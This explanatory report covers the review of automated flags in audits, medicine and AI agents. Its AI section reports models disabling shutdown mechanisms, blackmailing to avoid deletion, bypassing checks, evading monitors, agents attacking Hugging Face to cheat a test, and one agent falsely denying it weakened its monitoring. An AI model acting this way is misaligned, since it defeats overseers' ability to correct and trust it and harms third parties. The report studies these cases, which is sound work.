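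Governments can also use flags selectively, pursuing those on their opponents' contracts and ignoring those on their allies'. Where most tenders carry the same flag, they would have many to choose from. Resimić adds that powerful people could influence a tool's design to protect their own interests. Defenders can reply that auditors without a tool can be just as selective, and that a tool at least leaves a record of the alerts nobody pursued. ALICE's automatic audits further limit officials' choice because they follow criteria set in advance. Outsiders can check for favouritism only if they can see those criteria and the reasons for closing each alert.

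### How integrity bodies divide the work

Anti-corruption agencies and audit offices mostly want AI to find and sort material, and people to draw the conclusions. Resimić describes an OECD survey on generative AI that covered 59 organisations in 39 countries. For investigations and audits, the organisations saw the most value in using it to gather evidence and review documents, but few had advanced projects.

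The OECD advises such bodies to start with low-risk tasks and leave final decisions on sensitive matters to people. It also recommends that they document how they obtained and assessed AI-generated evidence, explain their reasoning in terms lay people understand, and provide a way to challenge decisions. Under the TCU's plan for Alice 360, the tool would also help decide who should investigate. General procurement auditors would keep items such as medicines and office services, and pass building works, complex IT and medical equipment to specialists.

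Even software that sorts documents can affect a case. The UK's Serious Fraud Office used software to find legally privileged material among 30 million documents in its Rolls-Royce bribery investigation. In February 2025, the office noticed that searches in its current system had missed documents because of formatting problems. According to Resimić, defence lawyers have asked whether software faults affected the disclosure of evidence in past cases, which could put convictions in doubt.

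## What changes when AI systems are flagged, or do the diagnosing?

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, searching the web and writing files. Developers monitor them for actions such as switching off a safety check. When an agent is flagged, people ask whether it meant to do what it did, which they don't ask about software that misses a document, because that software has no motive. The reviewer has to find the cause, as with a flagged paper or contract, but experience with people may be a poor guide to why a model acted.

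The cause of a flag determines the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to speed up a program, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if it was trying to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and its developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

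### Causes that can overlap

The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which later work found more innocent explanations. In one case, the instructions were ambiguous. Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one specified tool when that tool failed, and stopped doing so once the instructions covered that situation. Sometimes the test is at fault, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro took test scenarios for puzzles or simulations without consequences. Anthropic attributed risky shortcuts by its Claude Mythos Preview to excessive persistence at the user's task. It also found that Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones, because training had taught it to ignore text that looked like an attack.

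The remaining possibility is a harmful goal. The post calls a bad action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent but acted anyway. Persistence can be either, since an agent may knowingly break a rule just to finish its assignment.

Flagged behavior can have several causes at once. Training that rewards finished tasks may make a model persistent, and an impossible test may then trigger that persistence. Finding an ambiguous instruction therefore doesn't rule out training as another cause.

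Unlike people who study human misconduct, investigators of an AI system can put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail. They need access to the model and a saved record of its messages and files. A single rerun proves little, because a model can act differently each time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that calls this variability a fundamental limit on reconstructing an incident. Investigators can partly get around it by comparing how often a behaviour occurs under different conditions.

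### Why models appeared to resist shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and continued working. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes disabled the mechanism even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive to survive.

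Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published later that year, describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user's instructions conflicted because the model had to submit its answers at the end, which a shutdown would prevent. Even when the researchers told the model in advance to comply with a shutdown, it sometimes didn't. In its written reasoning for those runs, it always mentioned needing to finish the main task or save its progress. The researchers then rewrote the user's message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions.

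The table shows how often the model complied immediately, in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same precedence, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
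| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. If a wish to survive had driven the behaviour, the threat of replacement should have increased resistance, and finishing the maths first should have made little difference. The results fit a conflict between instructions much better.

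The 7% figure covers only runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem. Google DeepMind counted anything else as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown in every test. Besides setting the priority, the rewritten message told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated stopping as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that second change.

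The result also doesn't rule out rare resistance, since a true rate of up to about 0.3% is compatible with no failures in 1,000 runs. Other wordings worked less well. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's stricter instruction reduced resistance in most models, but that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Google DeepMind concluded that behaviour so sensitive to wording gives little evidence of a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

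A commenter on the post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. They argued that the model worked out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighed this reasoning. Because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, they thought the same reasoning could appear in many situations that nobody thought to write an instruction for. Someone replied that the experiment showed only a model protecting one assigned task, not a model that training has led to preserve itself in general. The commenter saw no real difference, because they expected the narrow reasoning to spread as models think harder about longer tasks. The experiment covers one short task, so it can't settle that question.

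Later experiments have not settled the question. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. The prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, so such wording cannot explain the result, but the model may still have treated the scenario as a puzzle.

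### Investigating OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

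To find out why, the researchers had an AI model classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as seeking access to or information about the program that scored the test, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

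The test was partly at fault. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look widely for ways to cheat. But having an impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent join the unauthorised communication. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 had been spread evenly over the tasks, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible one, which is several times the number that joined. The agents ran on different models and had different budgets, which may explain some of this difference.

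The agents recognised the harm in the attack. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The aim they recorded was mostly to get a passing score, which suggests persistence more than a wish to harm Hugging Face. Yet nearly all the agents that had been communicating for some hours joined in, and ethical doubts rarely limited what they did.

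Why the models had these tendencies remains unknown. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't run the kinds of tests Google DeepMind had run, such as giving the same model solvable tasks to see whether the cheating stopped.

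In October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence could explain why an agent removed an obstacle to its task, but it explains the denial less well. A false denial can be a deliberate lie or a mistake by the model about what it did.

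### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

These investigations relied heavily on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In the shutdown case, it led investigators to the experiment that explained the behaviour. But a sentence in the reasoning does not necessarily cause the action that follows. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites two studies of tests in which models blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. Hopman and colleagues cut the rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing one instruction, which asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. A reviewer who assumed that the written reasoning explained the blackmail might have overlooked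 that instruction.

Stated reasoning may also be getting less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Harmless-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of a harmless motive than it used to be. But ignoring the reasoning would be worse. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

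Incriminating reasoning is harder to dismiss, since a model trying to hide a motive would have little reason to write it down. METR found agents openly planning to falsify the records of their actions, apparently because they believed the scoring program would not read their reasoning. But a model that thinks it is in a test may be going along with the scenario without believing it is real. In 96% of cases in one of the UK institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in some runs despite the advance instruction, and in 89% of those runs it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

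A model's stated reasoning is most useful as a source of explanations to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors, and the new check blocked the change until someone fixed them. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, often after writing that fixing the errors "would be a lot of work".

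Fewer errors led to fewer workarounds, as expected if the amount of work was the reason. The model never said that a person in the same position should leave the errors alone, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating, so there was no sign of a cover-up. They concluded that the model was in effect lazy, with no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that it might have recognised the test.

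### AI systems that trust what they read

METR's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

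The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One wrote up a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, but its account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the case, it made the diagnosis worse by saying the first account might have overstated the problem.

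*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured a related weakness in language models that audit code for security flaws. Such models often work with a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Models judged them under six conditions: with no notes from the tool, all the true notes, only the relevant ones, only irrelevant ones, or one of two kinds of invented note. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that a check in the repaired version was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

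True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points in one model, deepseek-chat, and by 13 to 19 points in four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. A false assurance gives the model no such reason to look. In a replication on seven models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more on average than false alarms did.

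Misreading the code does not seem to be the main cause. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao checked 337 of deepseek-chat's statements about program structure and found no errors. In early security audits, the model sometimes abandoned its own correct judgment to follow a note. It judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them, but only 5 or 6 when the notes were given as a checklist. After working through the checklist, it was more likely to call a function safe.

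Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not replicate on new functions. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then saw which notes had failed when it did the audit. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did not lower it when the notes were true. In a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

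Because the false notes were invented, the study does not show how often real tools give false assurances. But it suggests that developers should verify a tool's assurances before a model relies on them, even though alarms usually attract more attention.

### Finding the step that went wrong

AI systems also diagnose failures in teams of agents. Suppose one agent looks up sales for the wrong year, a second converts the figures into euros, and a third adds them up correctly. The final total is wrong because of the first agent's mistake, which is the decisive error. Researchers usually define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that later steps often just pass an earlier error along, and that some steps that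 look suspicious contain errors that another agent has already corrected.

The method starts from the failed answer and works back through the information each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model predicts which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Nobody reruns the task to test the prediction.

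Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, instead asked recent models directly, using short logs that averaged nine steps and long logs that averaged 29. The table combines the two studies, which drew on the same collection of failed runs but not exactly the same sample.

| Who made the diagnosis | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs |
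|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 4% | 29% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Method of Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 50% | 33% | 67% | 74% |

Even in the best results for long logs, models miss the decisive step about six times in ten. They are better at naming the responsible agent, which can at least show a developer which part of the system to inspect. Reading a few steps either side of the model's guess may not be enough to find the decisive one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that a small model's guesses on long logs were often more than 30 steps off.

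The procedure seems to matter as much as the model. When Liao and colleagues simply gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the whole log, it found the right step in 16% of short logs and 5% of long ones. With their method, it did about as well as the much newer models that Zheng and colleagues had asked directly.

Small differences in the table mean little. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 long logs, so the gap between 25% and 39% is a difference of four logs. The whole collection has 184 failed runs, and *DCFA* (2026) describes it as the only widely adopted benchmark for this task. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), GPT-4o produced the runs, so they may not reflect the mistakes current agents make.

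Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's answer can leave out information the model has. They trained a simple classifier to find the decisive step in a log from the internal activity of small models as they processed it. For Qwen 7B, the classifier was right on 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14%. Part of the gap may exist because the classifier was trained on similar logs with known answers and could have learned where errors tend to occur.

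Someone has to label the decisive errors in larger collections of failed runs, and researchers are starting to use AI for this too. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each picked a step as the cause of the failure in 1,496 runs. All three picked the same step in 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. If the models tend to mistake the same symptoms for causes, some of the unanimous labels will be wrong, and reviewing only the disagreements will not catch them.

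## When do reviewers accept a wrong output or miss what was not flagged?

People who review a single tool's output can also miss its mistakes. They may act on a wrong output (a commission error) or overlook a problem the tool did not flag (an omission error). Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

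In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

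Doctors given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given partly wrong advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received wrong advice on only three of the six cases. If the whole gap in reasoning scores came from those three cases, the second group scored about 23 points lower on them. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

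An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the tool. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
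|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones. For example, a radiologist who would rate 60% of mammograms correctly alone might rate 80% correctly with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. The drop would be 60 points, but the harm from wrong suggestions would be 40 points.

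### Attention, effort and anchoring

People may accept a wrong output because they stop looking once they have an answer, a mental shortcut that Mosier and colleagues described in 1998. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports an experiment in which people with an imperfect automated aid missed events it did not flag (omission errors) and followed its wrong advice (commission errors).

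Checking also takes effort, and some designs make rejecting an output more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had prepared them by hand. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

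Participants who had to enter the right value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort explanation predicts, but wrongly rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore made people more likely to agree but not less accurate overall. A flagging system that requires a written reason only from reviewers who disagree could have the same effect, which would do more harm than good where missed errors are worse than needless corrections.

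Some errors were hard to see. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have made without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

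Participants whose first three figures were all wrong treated the remaining seven much the same as those whose first three were all right. Offering a bonus to the top 10% did not clearly improve accuracy either, though the bonus was only £0.75 and few people could expect to win it.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can affect even a reviewer who does check. Researchers can measure how far advice pulls a numerical estimate:

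Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the tool says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a variant of this measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task with a real AI tool at least two weeks later. The average weight was 0.51. It was 0.54 when the experts had only ten seconds per image and 0.48 when there was no countdown.

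A weight near 0.5 can be rational, since averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. The tool reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the experts also moved towards the tool's estimate when it was poor, although less strongly.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate. The tool made estimates more precise on average, but it overturned slightly more correct judgments than incorrect ones.

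The 7% figure is a share of all judgments, including those in which the tool was right, so the chance of giving up a correct answer when the tool is wrong must be higher. But experts sometimes change their minds without any advice, and a second unaided round would have shown how many of the 38 switches would have happened anyway.

### When a tool gets worse

Reviewers might also defer to a tool because it seems more capable than they are. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when that belief becomes false. They told 48 participants that an AI tool for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks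 of ten. The tool was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the tool was always wrong, and participants agreed with it 42% of the time. Some of that agreement came from their own mistakes. But half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the tool's answer, and their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. In the last three blocks, people did worse with the tool than without it. Having to answer first did not improve accuracy overall.

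Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue.

Average trust in the tool fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, and sooner. Those who answered first became less confident in their unaided judgments even though these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the tool. Fatigue could also have lowered confidence, because the blocks always came in the same order.

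In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. However, fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their views, and people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

### When outcomes contradict the tool

The participants in the heart-sound trial could check the tool only against their own judgment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also gave doctors evidence of patient outcomes. They recruited people online who said they were practising physicians and showed each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient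 recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
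|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices helped make the false labels look true. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the treatment rates in the table, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. To notice the error, the doctor had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients.

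The useless drug was even harder to detect. A typical doctor treated 23 or 24 of the "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 recover, which made the drug look effective. The evidence against it was that most of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered.

Vinas and colleagues, unlike Beck and colleagues, found no effect of attitudes to AI, but they measured these only in the first experiment. They also warn that real doctors know far more about their patients. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification.

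### Is automation really the cause?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for alternatives. If so, calling the error automation bias wrongly attributes a general weakness in reasoning to the use of machines.

None of the experiments above compared wrong advice from an AI with the same advice from a person, so their results can't resolve this objection. A test would need three groups working on the same cases: one with no advice, one with wrong advice labeled as a person's, and one with the same wrong advice labeled as an AI's. If, for example, the groups scored 80%, 65% and 60%, wrong advice in general would account for 15 points of the loss and the AI label for only five.

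In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. If experts correct less of the error when the score is labelled as AI, the label is part of the reason.

A label can also change how accurate people expect advice to be, and it is sensible to give more weight to a source with a better record. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) therefore held accuracy constant in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish doctors a diagnostic signal for urinary tract infections, described either as an AI prediction or as the result of a familiar dipstick test.

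*Do as AI say* (2021) supports the objection with a medical experiment. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using advice written by human experts, some of which was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy whichever label it had. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. The study used only eight cases, and its sample leaned towards less experienced doctors.

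The work of Vinas and colleagues is consistent with this. Their earlier experiments with members of the public did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based, yet participants trusted the false labels much as the physicians later did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two samples differed in profession as well as in what they were told.

The objection is about what causes the errors, which occur either way. Giving a wrong output too much weight is still automation bias, even if a colleague's note would have had the same effect. But the cause matters for prevention. Teaching people about a tool's limits should help if the problem is that they are too impressed by machines. If any ready-made answer narrows their thinking, a warning about AI may do little, as seems to have happened with the trained doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

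### Problems that the tool did not flag

Omission errors are harder to study because there is no flag to check. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer. It flags 45 of those and 500 healthy scans. A hospital can find the false positives by following up the 545 flagged patients, but the five missed cancers are among 9,455 unflagged scans. An auditor who rechecked unflagged scans at random would have to read about 1,900 to find each missed cancer.

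*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi et al., 2004) tested specialists on mammograms with known diagnoses. The test set included many cancers that the software, which marks suspicious areas, had failed to mark. Specialists who used the software recognised fewer of these cancers than specialists who read the same films without it. The software is now old, and it failed far more often in the test than in normal use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current tools.

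An overall score can hide this loss. Suppose readers find 80 of 100 cancers on their own. With a tool that marks 90 of the 100, they find 85 of the marked cancers but only two of the ten unmarked ones. The total rises to 87, so the tool helps overall, but without it they might have found five of those ten. A hospital that looks only at the total would not learn that its readers have become worse at catching the cancers the tool misses.

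A missing mark also differs from an explicit "normal" result. The heart-sound tool labelled every recording normal or abnormal, so when it missed a murmur, the doctor saw a wrong label and could dispute it. A mammogram without marks has no such label, but a reader may still take it as reassurance, much as news readers can take a missing warning as a sign that a headline is true. The heart-sound trial's published scores combine missed murmurs with false alarms, so they do not show which kind of error doctors were more likely to accept.

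### Experts, novices and real work

More experienced reviewers are generally less likely to accept a wrong output, but the evidence on how much experience helps is uneven. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more years of practice gave the tool's estimates somewhat less weight. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of written breast-imaging cases, found that doctors later in their training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample included only 20 trainees.

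By contrast, the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues followed the same pattern as members of the public. This may be because the disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to use. An expert's main advantage is often independent evidence, such as knowing what a tumour looks like or how a patient has responded before. Experiments that remove this evidence can isolate the tool's effect, but they may exaggerate how much experts rely on the tool at work.

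*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Many found automation bias, but others found little or none, including among experts. The survey attributes these contradictions partly to vague task descriptions and too few tests with the tools' intended users. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it.

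Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although an unusual shadow on an X-ray could mislead both. A radiologist can therefore undervalue the AI in general and still be too confident when both make the same mistake.

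Errors can still be common in practice when average effects are weaker. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

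Experiments also contain far more wrong outputs than most working tools produce. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the altered set of written cases. If a clinic's tool is wrong in 2% of cases and its doctors accept a quarter of the wrong outputs, they will accept a wrong output in one case in 200. But doctors who rarely see the tool fail might check it less and accept more than a quarter, so an acceptance rate from an experiment may not hold in a clinic.

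### Losing the skill to work without the tool

Reviewers can catch a tool's errors only if they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined whether routine AI use weakens this ability. Four centres in Poland had introduced a tool that highlights possible polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

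Before doctors had the AI tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they had it, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. If the two groups of patients were alike, about one in 17 patients in the later group had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found before.

The study was observational, so something other than AI use, such as different patients or busier doctors, may have caused the drop. It had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the tool, and three months is too short to show whether the change lasts.

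Even if AI use caused the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the tool's highlights and searched less carefully when there were none, rather than lost any skill. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. Testing the same doctors on recorded examinations after several weeks without AI could help to separate these explanations, because attention and motivation should recover faster than lost skill.

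## When do reviewers dismiss correct flags or correct selectively?

Reviewers can also under-rely on a flagging system by rejecting correct flags. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software checks prescriptions and shows an alert if, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously. Doctors dismiss, or "override", most of these alerts. Some overrides are mistakes, but many are good decisions because a large share of the alerts do not matter for the patient.

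### How false alarms weaken true ones

True and false alerts usually look alike when they appear, so if doctors respond to fewer alerts because most have proved false, they will also respond to fewer true ones.

Ignoring alerts can be a reasonable choice. Responding is worthwhile if the alert's positive predictive value, multiplied by the harm that a response would prevent, exceeds the burden of responding. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check an alert, and ignoring a true one leads on average to five hours of extra treatment. Checking then saves time if more than one alert in 30 is true. If the harm could be fatal, checking is worthwhile even when true alerts are much rarer, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself justify ignoring alerts.

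Reviewers may also dismiss correct flags out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false positives can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. A doctor acting from habit may close even an unusually serious warning unread, while one who was judging whether each alert was worth the time would still stop for it.

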